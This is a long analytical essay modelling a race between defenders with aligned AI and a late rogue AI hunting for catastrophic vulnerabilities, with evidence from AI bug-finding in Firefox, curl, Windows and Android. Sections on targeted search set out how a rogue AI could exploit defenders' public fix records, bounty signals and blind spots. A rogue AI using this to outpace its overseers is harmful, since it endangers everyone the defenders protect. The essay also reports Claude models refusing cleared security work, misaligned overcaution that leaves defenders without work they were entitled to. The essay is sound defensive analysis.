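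This argument compares what the two sides have found at a given level of investment, whereas in the race the latecomer can strike as soon as it finds something. Suppose that K is 100, R is 99 and the latecomer has to attack on a fixed date. If its search has given it a 0.1 per cent chance of finding any particular vulnerability by then, it has about a 9 per cent chance of holding one that the defenders have missed. If longer searching raises that 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, its chance of holding one rises to 31 per cent. At 5 per cent, its chance falls to 3 per cent, because the defenders have by then found nearly everything. A latecomer that can attack at any moment has a 63 per cent chance of finding a vulnerability before the defenders do.

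The defenders benefit from anything that delays the rogue AI's attack after it discovers a vulnerability, such as the need to build equipment, because the delay gives them time to find the same vulnerability themselves.

### Anderson's part-time attacker

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described a race of this kind in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with 1 million bugs, each of which takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to show up. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year, so R is 10,000.

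After a year, Paddy can expect to have found one bug. Anderson writes that Brian has found 100,000 by then, with a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's bug is among them, but both figures are ten times too high. If there are a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours to find, 10,000,000 hours of testing turns up 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of them. Anderson gives the correct figures in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. He also imagines Brian drafting all of Britain's 50,000 computer science graduates there, which raises the testing to 100 million hours a year. The paper's figures would be right for that larger effort, so he may have mixed up the two cases. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, since Brian is even less likely to know about Paddy's bug.

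With these numbers, the formula implies that Paddy is practically certain to win. If both men kept going, Paddy could expect to find about 100 bugs before the other man did. Anderson concluded that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex, provided it contains enough different vulnerabilities for the statistics to apply.

That condition matters a lot for catastrophes. The example sets K at 100 times R, which may be reasonable for the bugs in an operating system. There is no similar reason to think that civilisation has a million separate catastrophic vulnerabilities. If it has three, the same R of 10,000 would give the latecomer about a 0.03 per cent chance of success.

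Anderson considered three ways around this problem, all of which amount to lowering K. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security. He thought this would change little, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers and again find one useful bug a year. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) blocks every bug of one type. Anderson points out that those bugs then count as only one vulnerability in the model. Third, developers could make the critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs, but he doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

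*System Evaluation and Assurance* also describes how software testers estimate the number of bugs that remain in a program. They plant 100 errors and give the program to someone who doesn't know where they are. If that person finds 70 of the planted errors and 70 real ones, about 30 real ones probably remain. The incumbents could try something similar by training an AI without information about a known danger and checking whether the AI rediscovers it. The less the planted errors resemble real ones, the less reliable the estimate is, and Anderson warns that the truth is almost always worse than the estimate. The incumbents' estimate would be especially unreliable for dangers unlike any already known.

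### What the model assumes

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson relies on similar simplifications: there are many independent bugs, testers find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. Under these assumptions, he proved that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. The same reasoning applies here. If the incumbents publish research that makes both searches twice as fast, R doesn't change and neither does the risk. Anderson presented his theorem as a way to identify which departures from the ideal case matter, and the race model is useful for the same reason. It makes five main assumptions:

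- The two searches are independent. A latecomer that looks where the defenders aren't looking will do better than the formula, and one that mostly repeats their search will do worse.
- Both sides start at the same time. The incumbents actually start earlier, so the formula overstates the risk from any vulnerability they close before the latecomer appears.
- The defenders close each vulnerability as soon as they find it. Closing takes time in practice, so the formula understates the risk. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would stop reading them.
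- The latecomer has unlimited time. If the defenders might catch it first, the risk is lower.
- Any vulnerability the latecomer finds is enough for a catastrophe. Many attacks need several steps or equipment that the latecomer doesn't have, which also lowers the risk.

Unlimited time makes a large difference in Anderson's example. If only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security and Paddy works alone, K and R are both 10,000, so he has a 63 per cent chance of eventually being the first to find at least one. But the typical bug would take even Brian about a century to find, so Paddy's chance of success in the first ten years is about 9 per cent. A latecomer in his position would have to stay hidden for a very long time or increase its resources.

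R should also compare how fast the two sides discover vulnerabilities, which is harder to measure than the hours or computers they use. Anderson notes that testers working for a software company are often much worse at finding flaws than people who really want to break the product. When a satellite broadcaster encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who had no legal way to watch it worked hard to break the encryption. If a latecomer's search is ten times as productive per hour as the defenders', a lead of 99 to 1 in hours is a lead of about 10 to 1 in discoveries. Aligned AIs might not lack motivation as human testers do, but that depends on how people train and instruct them.

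### AI agents in attack-and-defence contests

Some evidence about how AI performs on each side comes from hacking contests. In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical computers with security flaws, and each tries to break into the other's machine while protecting its own. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, October 2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all using Claude Sonnet 4.

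Across the 46 team results, the defending agent fixed at least one flaw 54 per cent of the time, while the attacking agent got into the other machine 28 per cent of the time. Defence did better by this measure, but the defending agents often broke something else while making repairs, for instance by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. They fixed a flaw and kept all services running in only 24 per cent of cases, and did so with no intruders in 15 per cent. Neither figure differs from the attackers' 28 per cent by a statistically significant amount.

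Balassone and colleagues take the result as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers, but it is weak evidence of parity. Counting only defences that kept services running, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Defenders also had full administrative access to their machine, while attackers began with only its network address. And a defender got credit for fixing a single flaw, which is much easier than finding them all.

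Both teams in the contest used the same model, so R was roughly 1, and the formula would give the attackers at least a 50 per cent chance whenever there was a flaw to find. They did much worse than that. One likely reason is the 15-minute limit, since few of the attacks got through all their stages. Another is that the defenders had access to their own machines, an advantage the formula leaves out. Nobody can work out K from the results, because the contest's organisers don't publish a list of the flaws in each machine.

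Contests like this can show which tasks AI agents find hard, and what defenders sacrifice when they have to keep a system working. Civilisation faces the same constraint, because it can't shut down its hospitals and power grids while it repairs them. But short matches between equal teams provide no direct evidence about a small attacker against a much larger defender. The consequences of losing also differ. Keeping intruders out in 95 per cent of matches would be an excellent result for a team, but if each attack could end civilisation, defenders with that success rate would probably not survive the first 20.

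*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than that study did, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on five pieces of software with flaws that had no public fix. Average scores were higher for repair in two cases and for attack in three. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because attack and repair were scored by different rules, but neither side had a consistent advantage.

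Their follow-up tests are more relevant to complete coverage. In one experiment, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then read the change and tried again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. This figure exaggerates the attackers' success, because they also won whenever a repair broke the software and the same agents continued from one round to the next. Heldt and colleagues also looked at 524 tests in which the original attack no longer worked. At least one other attack succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18 per cent. Some of those tests were on unfinished repairs, so 18 per cent isn't the failure rate of final fixes.

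Even a much lower failure rate would matter in the race. Suppose that 1 per cent of the defenders' fixes don't work, nobody notices, and the latecomer has unlimited time to find the vulnerabilities those fixes were meant to close. With K at 100, the latecomer would have at least a 63 per cent chance of success no matter how large R was. To reduce that risk, the defenders would have to test their fixes, preferably by having their own AIs attack them, because searching faster wouldn't help.

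## How much a head start removes

The simple race left out the defenders' head start. Its value depends on how thoroughly they search as well as how long. Let s be the expected number of times their search comes across a given vulnerability before the latecomer begins. If random searching takes the defenders a year, on average, to find a given vulnerability, then a three-year head start gives s = 3. By then some vulnerabilities will have turned up five or six times and others not at all. The chance that a given vulnerability hasn't turned up is e^(−s), where e is about 2.72, so at s = 3 about 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities are still open.

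The latecomer wins each open vulnerability with probability 1/(R + 1), as before. Its chance of reaching at least one first is therefore

1 − (1 − e^(−s)/(R + 1))^K

The table gives this risk for R = 99.

| Expected finds per vulnerability (s) | Share still open | Risk if K = 100 | Risk if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 31% | 97% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 74% |
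| 3 | 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

When there are many vulnerabilities, extra time helps defenders more than extra resources. If both sides start together, keeping the risk from 100 vulnerabilities down to 1 per cent requires an R of about 9,950. A head start of s = 4.6 achieves the same with an R of only 99. For 1,000 vulnerabilities, s has to rise by half, to 6.9, if R stays at 99, whereas without a head start R would have to rise tenfold. These figures assume that defenders fix each vulnerability as soon as they find it.

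### Vulnerabilities that are hard to find

The table also assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that ten of the hundred are so obscure that the same three years of searching gives s = 0.05 for each. The defenders will probably have found none of those ten. The risk rises from 5 per cent to about 13 per cent, and the obscure ten alone would make it 9 per cent.

Doubling the head start from three years to six lowers the risk only from 13 to 9 per cent, because by then the defenders have closed nearly all the ordinary vulnerabilities but hardly any of the obscure ones. They would need 180 years to search for the obscure ones as thoroughly as they search for the ordinary ones in three.

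But obscure vulnerabilities are hard for the latecomer to find too. At these rates the defenders need an average of 60 years to find one, and the latecomer, searching alone, would need almost 6,000. The 13 per cent includes victories that might come centuries later. If the defenders are sure to catch the latecomer within ten years, the total risk is about 6 per cent, and the ten obscure vulnerabilities contribute only about 1.5 points of that.

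So obscure vulnerabilities are mainly a danger if the latecomer can stay hidden for a very long time, or if searching gets faster. If better AI made both searches ten times as fast from the day the latecomer appeared, the latecomer's chance of success within ten years would rise back to about 12 per cent. Obscure vulnerabilities are also a danger if they are obscure only to the defenders, which depends on how similar the two searches are.

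### How long complete coverage takes

The defenders could avoid a race by fixing every vulnerability before the rogue AI arrives. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* calculates how long that would take. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but its mathematics applies to any finite list of vulnerabilities.

Suppose there are N possible attacks and the defenders test in rounds. In every round they have at least some chance, ε, of finding each attack that still works. They fix whatever they find before the next round, and their fixes last. The chance that a particular attack survives t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any of the N survives is at most N times as large. For this to fall to some small number δ, it is enough to test for about

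log(N/δ)/ε

rounds, using the natural logarithm. With 100 attacks and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, the defenders can be 99 per cent sure of complete coverage after 922 rounds. With a million attacks they need 1,843 rounds, only twice as many. But if the chance of finding each attack drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 100 attacks take 9,211 rounds.

The length of the list therefore matters much less than the difficulty of its hardest item. If none of the defenders' methods can find a particular vulnerability, ε is zero for it and the theorem gives no guarantee.

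In the head-start formula, 922 rounds is s = 9.2, twice the 4.6 that cut the risk to 1 per cent when there were 100 vulnerabilities. The difference comes from R. Defenders who stop at 4.6 have probably left one vulnerability open and are relying on searching 99 times as fast as the rogue AI to find it first, whereas continuing to 9.2 makes them safe even from a latecomer that searches as fast as they do.

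Two extensions make the theorem more realistic. The first lets one repair block a family of related attacks. If defenders test one of 100 attacks at random in each round and each repair blocks only that attack, blocking all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair blocks a family, it takes about 29 rounds. The second extension lets repairs fail. If only half of them work, the guaranteed time doubles, as long as testers can find the attack again and retry the repair. Failed repairs that nobody notices are a worse problem, because they keep the risk in the simple race from falling below a certain level.

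The defenders also have to keep looking. The theorem still holds if their chance of finding an attack declines over time, provided the chances from all the rounds add up to infinity. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular vulnerability in the first year, then halve their effort every year because they are finding less and the money goes elsewhere. The yearly chances add up to only 20 per cent, and there is about an 81 per cent chance that they never find it.

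### A list that keeps growing

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* also considers a list of possible attacks that grows without limit, as it does when AI systems accept ever longer inputs. If the defenders always have some chance of finding each attack once it becomes possible, they eventually close any given attack, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

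Defenders can eventually close every vulnerability and still leave some open at any moment. Suppose that one new vulnerability appears every day and the defenders close each one after exactly ten days. After the first ten days, ten are always open, and a rogue AI that arrives late could use one of them before the defenders close it.

Technology in general has some features of a fixed list of vulnerabilities and some of a growing one. The human body changes very slowly, so the list of ways known chemicals can poison it is nearly fixed. Software is at the other extreme, because every new release may contain new flaws. Bostrom's urn also implies a growing list. The finite theorem assumes that fixes last, but some don't. For example, when a vaccine stockpile expires, the vulnerability it had closed reopens.

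A head start can't remove every vulnerability if new ones keep appearing. The earlier example starts with 100 vulnerabilities, each of which takes a year of searching to find. If five new ones appear every year, about ten are open after three years instead of five, and about five remain open on average however long the defenders continue. Aligned AI would reduce that number only if it sped up the defenders' search more than it sped up invention. If it made both ten times as fast, fifty new vulnerabilities would appear each year, each would stay open for about a tenth of a year, and about five would still be open at a time.

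Defenders could also give themselves a small head start on each new technology by searching it before release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar plan to have AI check each change to the browser's code as programmers add it, instead of only scanning the existing files. Without this head start, with one new vulnerability a year and R at 99, the latecomer had about a 40 per cent chance over 50 years of finding at least one before the defenders did. If the defenders search every new technology to s = 3 before releasing it, that chance falls to about 2.5 per cent.

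A head start works better for things that defenders build and can hold back, such as software or a new kind of power grid, than for knowledge. If advances in biology make a dangerous pathogen easier to design, no company has a product to delay, and the rogue AI may be able to work out the design as soon as the underlying science is public.

### From sparse to dense search

Until recently, attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of a program's code, because programs were enormous and skilled people were scarce. They seldom found the same flaws, so most of the flaws an attacker found were still unpatched. AI models can read whole programs cheaply, which makes it possible for defenders to search nearly all of the code and find most of its flaws.

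Coverage has to be very high before an attacker is likely to run out of open flaws. Suppose an attacker has found five flaws at random. The chance that at least one is still open is 97 per cent at 50 per cent coverage, 41 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 5 per cent at 99 per cent coverage. Dense search helps defenders sooner when an attack needs several flaws together. Attacks on Firefox usually do, because the browser isolates each website from the rest of the computer. If the attacker needs two of its five flaws to be open, the chances at those three levels of coverage fall to 81 per cent, 8 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

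One analyst estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had together with earlier models and tools found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. This figure is a judgement, and nobody has measured it. The analyst reasoned that nobody had ever searched most of that code for flaws, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right lines. Errors that depend on precise timing and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols are exceptions. If the estimate is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. But an attacker who found five of the severe flaws at random would still have a 67 to 83 per cent chance of holding at least one that defenders had missed.

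In the move from sparse to dense search, both sides increase their effort, which *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues helps attackers first and defenders later. The paper models a program with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently and at random. The attacker can then expect to hold A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 if each side finds one. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

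They find the same pattern in land warfare. A wall along half a border is worth little, because an army can go round it, and a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. In 1940 the German army exploited the gap that France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, left along the Belgian frontier.

A head start lets the defenders get through the dangerous middle stage before there is anyone to exploit it. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the late AI finds five. If the defenders have also found only five, then on average 4.75 of the AI's five will be flaws they have missed. If they have already found 95, that average falls to 0.25.

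The model leaves out new flaws and assumes the hundredth flaw takes no more effort to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, though they would make the last stage take more effort. They think defence would win decisively if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Some kinds of attack may never reach the stage where more effort on both sides helps defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship defending itself against missiles. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target and the ship fires two at every missile, one missile in 100 gets through on average. Increasing both sides tenfold, from 100 missiles and 200 interceptors to 1,000 and 2,000, therefore raises the number that get through from one to ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill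 the air with enough interceptors to block every path. They leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so it is an open question whether defence against the most worrying catastrophes would reach the stage where more effort on both sides helps it.

### Are the flaws in Firefox and curl running out?

If vulnerabilities differ in how hard they are to find, a search can look finished long before it is. In the example with ninety ordinary vulnerabilities and ten obscure ones, defenders searching at a steady rate would find about 57 in the first year, then 21, 8, 3 and 1 in the next four years. About ten would still be open after five years, nearly all of them obscure. The defenders could infer from the falling count that they had dealt with the ordinary vulnerabilities, but they would learn almost nothing from it about the obscure ones.

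Software projects that AI has scanned repeatedly offer a real case for comparison. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two early rounds on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws, and a first pass with Mythos Preview led to 271 more in the April 2026 release. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, and Mozilla argues that the number of flaws is large but finite, so defenders can now win. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, makes a stronger claim in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He believes automated techniques can cover, "as far as we can tell", the full space of bugs that cause vulnerabilities.

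Mozilla's engineers were more cautious a few weeks later. They had fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and wrote that they hadn't yet found them all. Some of the flaws they fixed were 15 or 20 years old.

Six months later, new tools were still finding more flaws. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported that Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 flaws that OpenAI's tools had helped to find. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that a newer model had found 81. The two counts may include some of the same flaws. Both are below Mythos's 271, which fits the prediction that no later model will match it, but neither suggests that the flaws have run out.

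These totals are a poor guide to the trend. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Firefox moved to a faster release schedule in September and now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw instead of grouping them. They warn against measuring security by the number of published vulnerabilities. Firefox also gets new code all the time, so some of the recently found flaws may be new. The searchers' tools have improved too, which can hide a decline in the number of flaws left to find.

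A program can still have many flaws after an AI scan finds almost none. This happened with curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data. In spring 2026, Mythos examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and found only one flaw, of low severity, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Other AI tools were already finding many more flaws, and the June release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*.

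The security firm Aisle, which found the 25-year-old flaw with its own AI system, said the simple flaws in curl were long gone. Хакер's *В curl исправили уязвимость 25-летней давности* (2026) reports that, in Aisle's view, researchers now have to look in old protocols and rarely used parts of the code. The model predicts this once defenders have closed the ordinary vulnerabilities. But it didn't mean that the supply was nearly exhausted. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the firm with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, though few other projects have had their code examined as closely as curl's.

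Not all the later finds were minor. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one of the 22 was of high severity. Curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021. Ten days after the release that fixed the 22, the project had confirmed 13 more and had been receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

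The best sign that curl's serious flaws are running out came in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's automatic scanning service. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. Fewer were confirmed partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A scan by one service is also limited evidence, as the earlier Mythos scan showed.

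Stenberg is considering whether curl should leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial. That would be reasonable for a small team with too many reports to read. Defenders against a global catastrophe would have to keep searching, because a search that finds only trivial flaws may have missed the few vulnerabilities that are hardest to find.

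## Broad search, targeted search and overlap between the two sides

The calculations so far assume that both sides search everywhere at random and independently of each other. A real latecomer would probably choose its targets. It might also run on an AI model much like the defenders' models, in which case both sides could find or miss the same vulnerabilities.

### Concentrating on one target

If finding a vulnerability is a matter of luck, a small attacker that concentrates on one target makes its first discovery no sooner than if it spreads its effort, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose there are ten areas to search, each with one vulnerability, and an attacker that spends all its time on one area needs ten months on average to find the vulnerability there. If it divides its time equally among the ten areas, each vulnerability takes 100 months on average to find, but the first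 discovery still comes after ten months on average because the attacker has ten chances at once.

Concentrating on one area can even lower a latecomer's chance of success. With R at 99 and 100 vulnerabilities, a latecomer that searches everywhere has a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least one first. If it commits itself to one area, it searches there 100 times as fast, against the defenders' 99. Its chance still falls to 100/199, or about 50 per cent, because it is not searching anywhere else if the defenders get there first.

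Concentration does help when a discovery takes a fixed amount of work, for example when someone has to reconstruct how an undocumented control system operates before its weakness becomes visible. A half-finished investigation is then worth nothing. Suppose that each of K targets hides one vulnerability, which takes the latecomer W hours to uncover. The defenders work R times as fast, so each target takes them W/R hours, and they go through the list one target at a time in random order. During the W hours that the latecomer spends on its target, the defenders finish R targets. The latecomer's target is among them with probability R/K, so the latecomer wins with probability

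1 − R/K

as long as R is smaller than K. If R is larger than K, the defenders finish the whole list before the latecomer finishes anything, so it never wins.

For example, suppose R is 50 and the defenders need a week for each target, so the latecomer needs 50 weeks. If there are 200 targets, the defenders have closed 50 by the time the latecomer finishes one, and it has a 75 per cent chance of success. If there are 40 targets, the defenders close them all ten weeks before the latecomer finishes. A latecomer that divided its time equally among the 200 targets would need 10,000 weeks to finish any of them, and would certainly lose.

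The defenders should concentrate too. If they worked on all 200 targets at once, they would finish none before week 200, and the latecomer would be certain to win.

An attacker does better by concentrating its effort than by spreading it thin, but the defenders are still better off when finding a vulnerability takes a fixed amount of work than when it depends on luck. A small searcher can get lucky early in a random search, but it cannot shorten a job that takes 50 weeks. Under random search with R at 50, the latecomer would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one vulnerability before the defenders if there were 200, and a 55 per cent chance if there were 40.

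Real searches involve some of each. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models twelve core components of Windows, without source code or any hint of where the flaws were. Each model had the same output budget for each component. Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last, as one would expect if it was running out of flaws it could find. GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and then 43, so the stronger model benefited from continuing to search. Reading more of the code didn't obviously help, since the number of functions a model had read barely correlated with the number of flaws it found. In one case, six models read a flawed function early on but never reported the flaw, while a seventh reported it only after writing about ten times as much.

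In another test, AI models found more bugs when the search was divided up. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find 2,457 ordinary bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects later fixed. A model checking a whole project in one session found fewer than 1 per cent of them. When the projects were split into small batches of files and each batch got its own session, Claude Sonnet 5 found about 13 times as many of the bugs for 4.5 times the cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna found about 8 times as many for roughly 15 times the cost. Splitting the search therefore found more bugs per dollar with Claude Sonnet 5 but fewer with GPT-5.6 Luna. Defenders can use the same method on every batch.

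### Choosing where the defenders have not looked

A latecomer can gain more from knowing what the defenders are doing. In the case with 200 targets, defenders with a one-year head start have closed 52 when the latecomer begins, and they close another 50 while it works.

| What the latecomer knows | Its chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defenders' progress | 49% |
| Which targets the defenders have already closed | 66% |
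| The order in which they will take the rest | 100% |

Such knowledge also helps under random search, because the latecomer can skip areas where nothing is left to find. With 10 vulnerabilities and R at 99, a latecomer's chance rises from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent if it abandons each area as soon as the defenders close the vulnerability there.

Some of this information is public. Software companies announce their fixes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reports of flaws in 2025 and later adjusted its rewards around the categories it valued most. Such rewards indicate where defenders want people to look. Researchers at Berkeley also keep a daily census of the flaws that AI systems find, sorted by type. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) recommends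 this census as a check on its own sample.

Public records are much less informative about areas where nothing has happened. If nobody has announced a fix, the defenders may have looked and found nothing, or nobody may have looked. The latecomer also has to guess which targets contain a vulnerability. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 targets do, and that the defenders have no head start. The latecomer's chance of success with its first target falls from 75 per cent to 7.5 per cent. If it keeps trying new targets at random, its total chance of success is about 14 per cent, and it has to stay hidden for almost three years.

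The defenders' search could have gaps where their own AI models refuse to look for vulnerabilities. *MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI agents could find flaws in 13 Android apps and build working attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42 per cent, even though Anthropic had cleared the account for security work. The researchers saw no refusals from the other three agents. A late rogue AI that wasn't trained to refuse could search where these models decline to. But the defenders control their own models, so they can close this gap by changing the training or using a different model.

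The defenders can also make their plans harder to guess, for instance by choosing some targets at random and keeping the list secret. If they expect the latecomer to resemble one of their own models, they can ask that model which targets it would attack and start with those. In the example without a head start, a latecomer always loses if it chooses one of the first 50 targets on the defenders' list.

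### When both sides find the same flaws

Overlap between the flaws each side finds can matter more than the defenders' overall coverage. In the earlier example, an attacker with five randomly found flaws had a 41 per cent chance of having at least one that was still open at 90 per cent coverage. With the same overall coverage, that chance falls to 5 per cent if the defenders have closed 99 per cent of the flaws this attacker can find, and rises to 97 per cent if they have closed only half.

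Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have seen a lot of overlap in the bugs people find. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Project leader Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" from different people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*. These accounts don't give a rate, and they come from people who notice duplicates because they have to read them. They also leave out flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

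HoF-Bench measures overlap under controlled conditions. Written by people employed by or affiliated with Aisle, the security firm that found many of the flaws in curl, it tests whether ten small, cheap models can rediscover 95 flaws that Aisle's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. Each model received the vulnerable code and a list of one to seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw. It made four identical attempts at each flaw with a short briefing on how the component works, and four without. Another AI model judged the reports without being told which model had written them. A report counted as a success only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and consequence as the original finding.

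The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. With the briefing, the weakest rediscovered 38. All the models' passes together found 84, leaving 11 that no model found. Another 21 were found by all ten models. If the models had succeeded and failed independently, one would expect fewer than one flaw in either group. The models tended strongly to find the same flaws, and the programming language explained much of this pattern. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

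Individual passes were far less predictable. Of the flaws that each model found at least once in four identical passes, 62 per cent on aggregate were missed in at least one other pass. A single empty scan is therefore weak evidence that the same model would find nothing next time. This randomness gives a late rogue AI some chance of beating a larger search, but the defenders can run more passes. If a model has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw on each pass, 20 independent passes would miss it only 0.3 per cent of the time. Real passes are somewhat correlated, so the defenders also benefit from using different models. One pass from each of the four leading models found about 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes of the best model.

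Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to read. This was a large advantage, so two real searches would find the same flaws less often. They also chose flaws that an AI had already found. All 95 were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Even when given the right file, models may rarely rediscover a known flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found or very probably found in operating systems and video software. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.) The models together solved only two of the six tasks, although GPT-5.5 came across one of the other four flaws while looking for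 a different one in the same file. The models usually settled too early on another plausible problem.

The gap between the two tests is smaller than their results of 65 out of 95 and 5 out of 18 suggest. All six of the Mythos flaws were in C code, where the median model in HoF-Bench found only 31 per cent of flaws even after four passes. David and Gervais also limited each stage of an attempt to 15 minutes, and the models they used are no longer among the strongest. Their result suggests that a more capable model can find flaws that weaker models repeatedly miss. This favours whichever side has the better AI, which would be the latecomer if it overtook the incumbents.

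Models' findings overlap less when the models choose where to look. The seven models in the Windows test found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, and only 16 of these came from more than one model. The overlap was low partly because the weaker models found few flaws of any kind and each model searched each component once. But repeated searches by the same model also found different flaws. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol again with various analysis tools, it found 76 more flaws that still worked on the newer version, 58 of which appeared in only one run.

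The Android test shows both patterns. Its agents found 19 distinct flaws, and three of these accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. But when the agents had only the finished apps, without source code, three of the five agents each found a flaw that none of the others found.

Paina and colleagues find the same combination in ordinary bugs. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked what other models found. Another model had an 87 per cent chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding one that none of them had. Their data fit well with a statistical model in which nearly every run reports a stable core of bugs and there is an endless supply of rare ones.

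Defenders who search first with similar tools can fix nearly all the vulnerabilities that are easy to find. Those that are hard to find matter only if there are many of them. Suppose the defenders make 99 search passes and the rogue AI makes one. If each pass has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular vulnerability, the defenders find it 99 per cent of the time. If each pass has a 0.1 per cent chance, they find it only 9 per cent of the time. If there are a thousand vulnerabilities that hard to find, the rogue AI has about a 60 per cent chance of finding one that the defenders missed, compared with about 1 per cent if there are ten.

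### Shared blind spots

A vulnerability that both sides miss stays open. It does no harm as long as neither side can find it, but the defenders may wrongly take finding nothing as evidence of safety. If the latecomer then learns a way to find it that the defenders lack, their greater effort no longer helps them. Given unlimited time, the latecomer will eventually find the vulnerability, whether R is 99 or 9,999.

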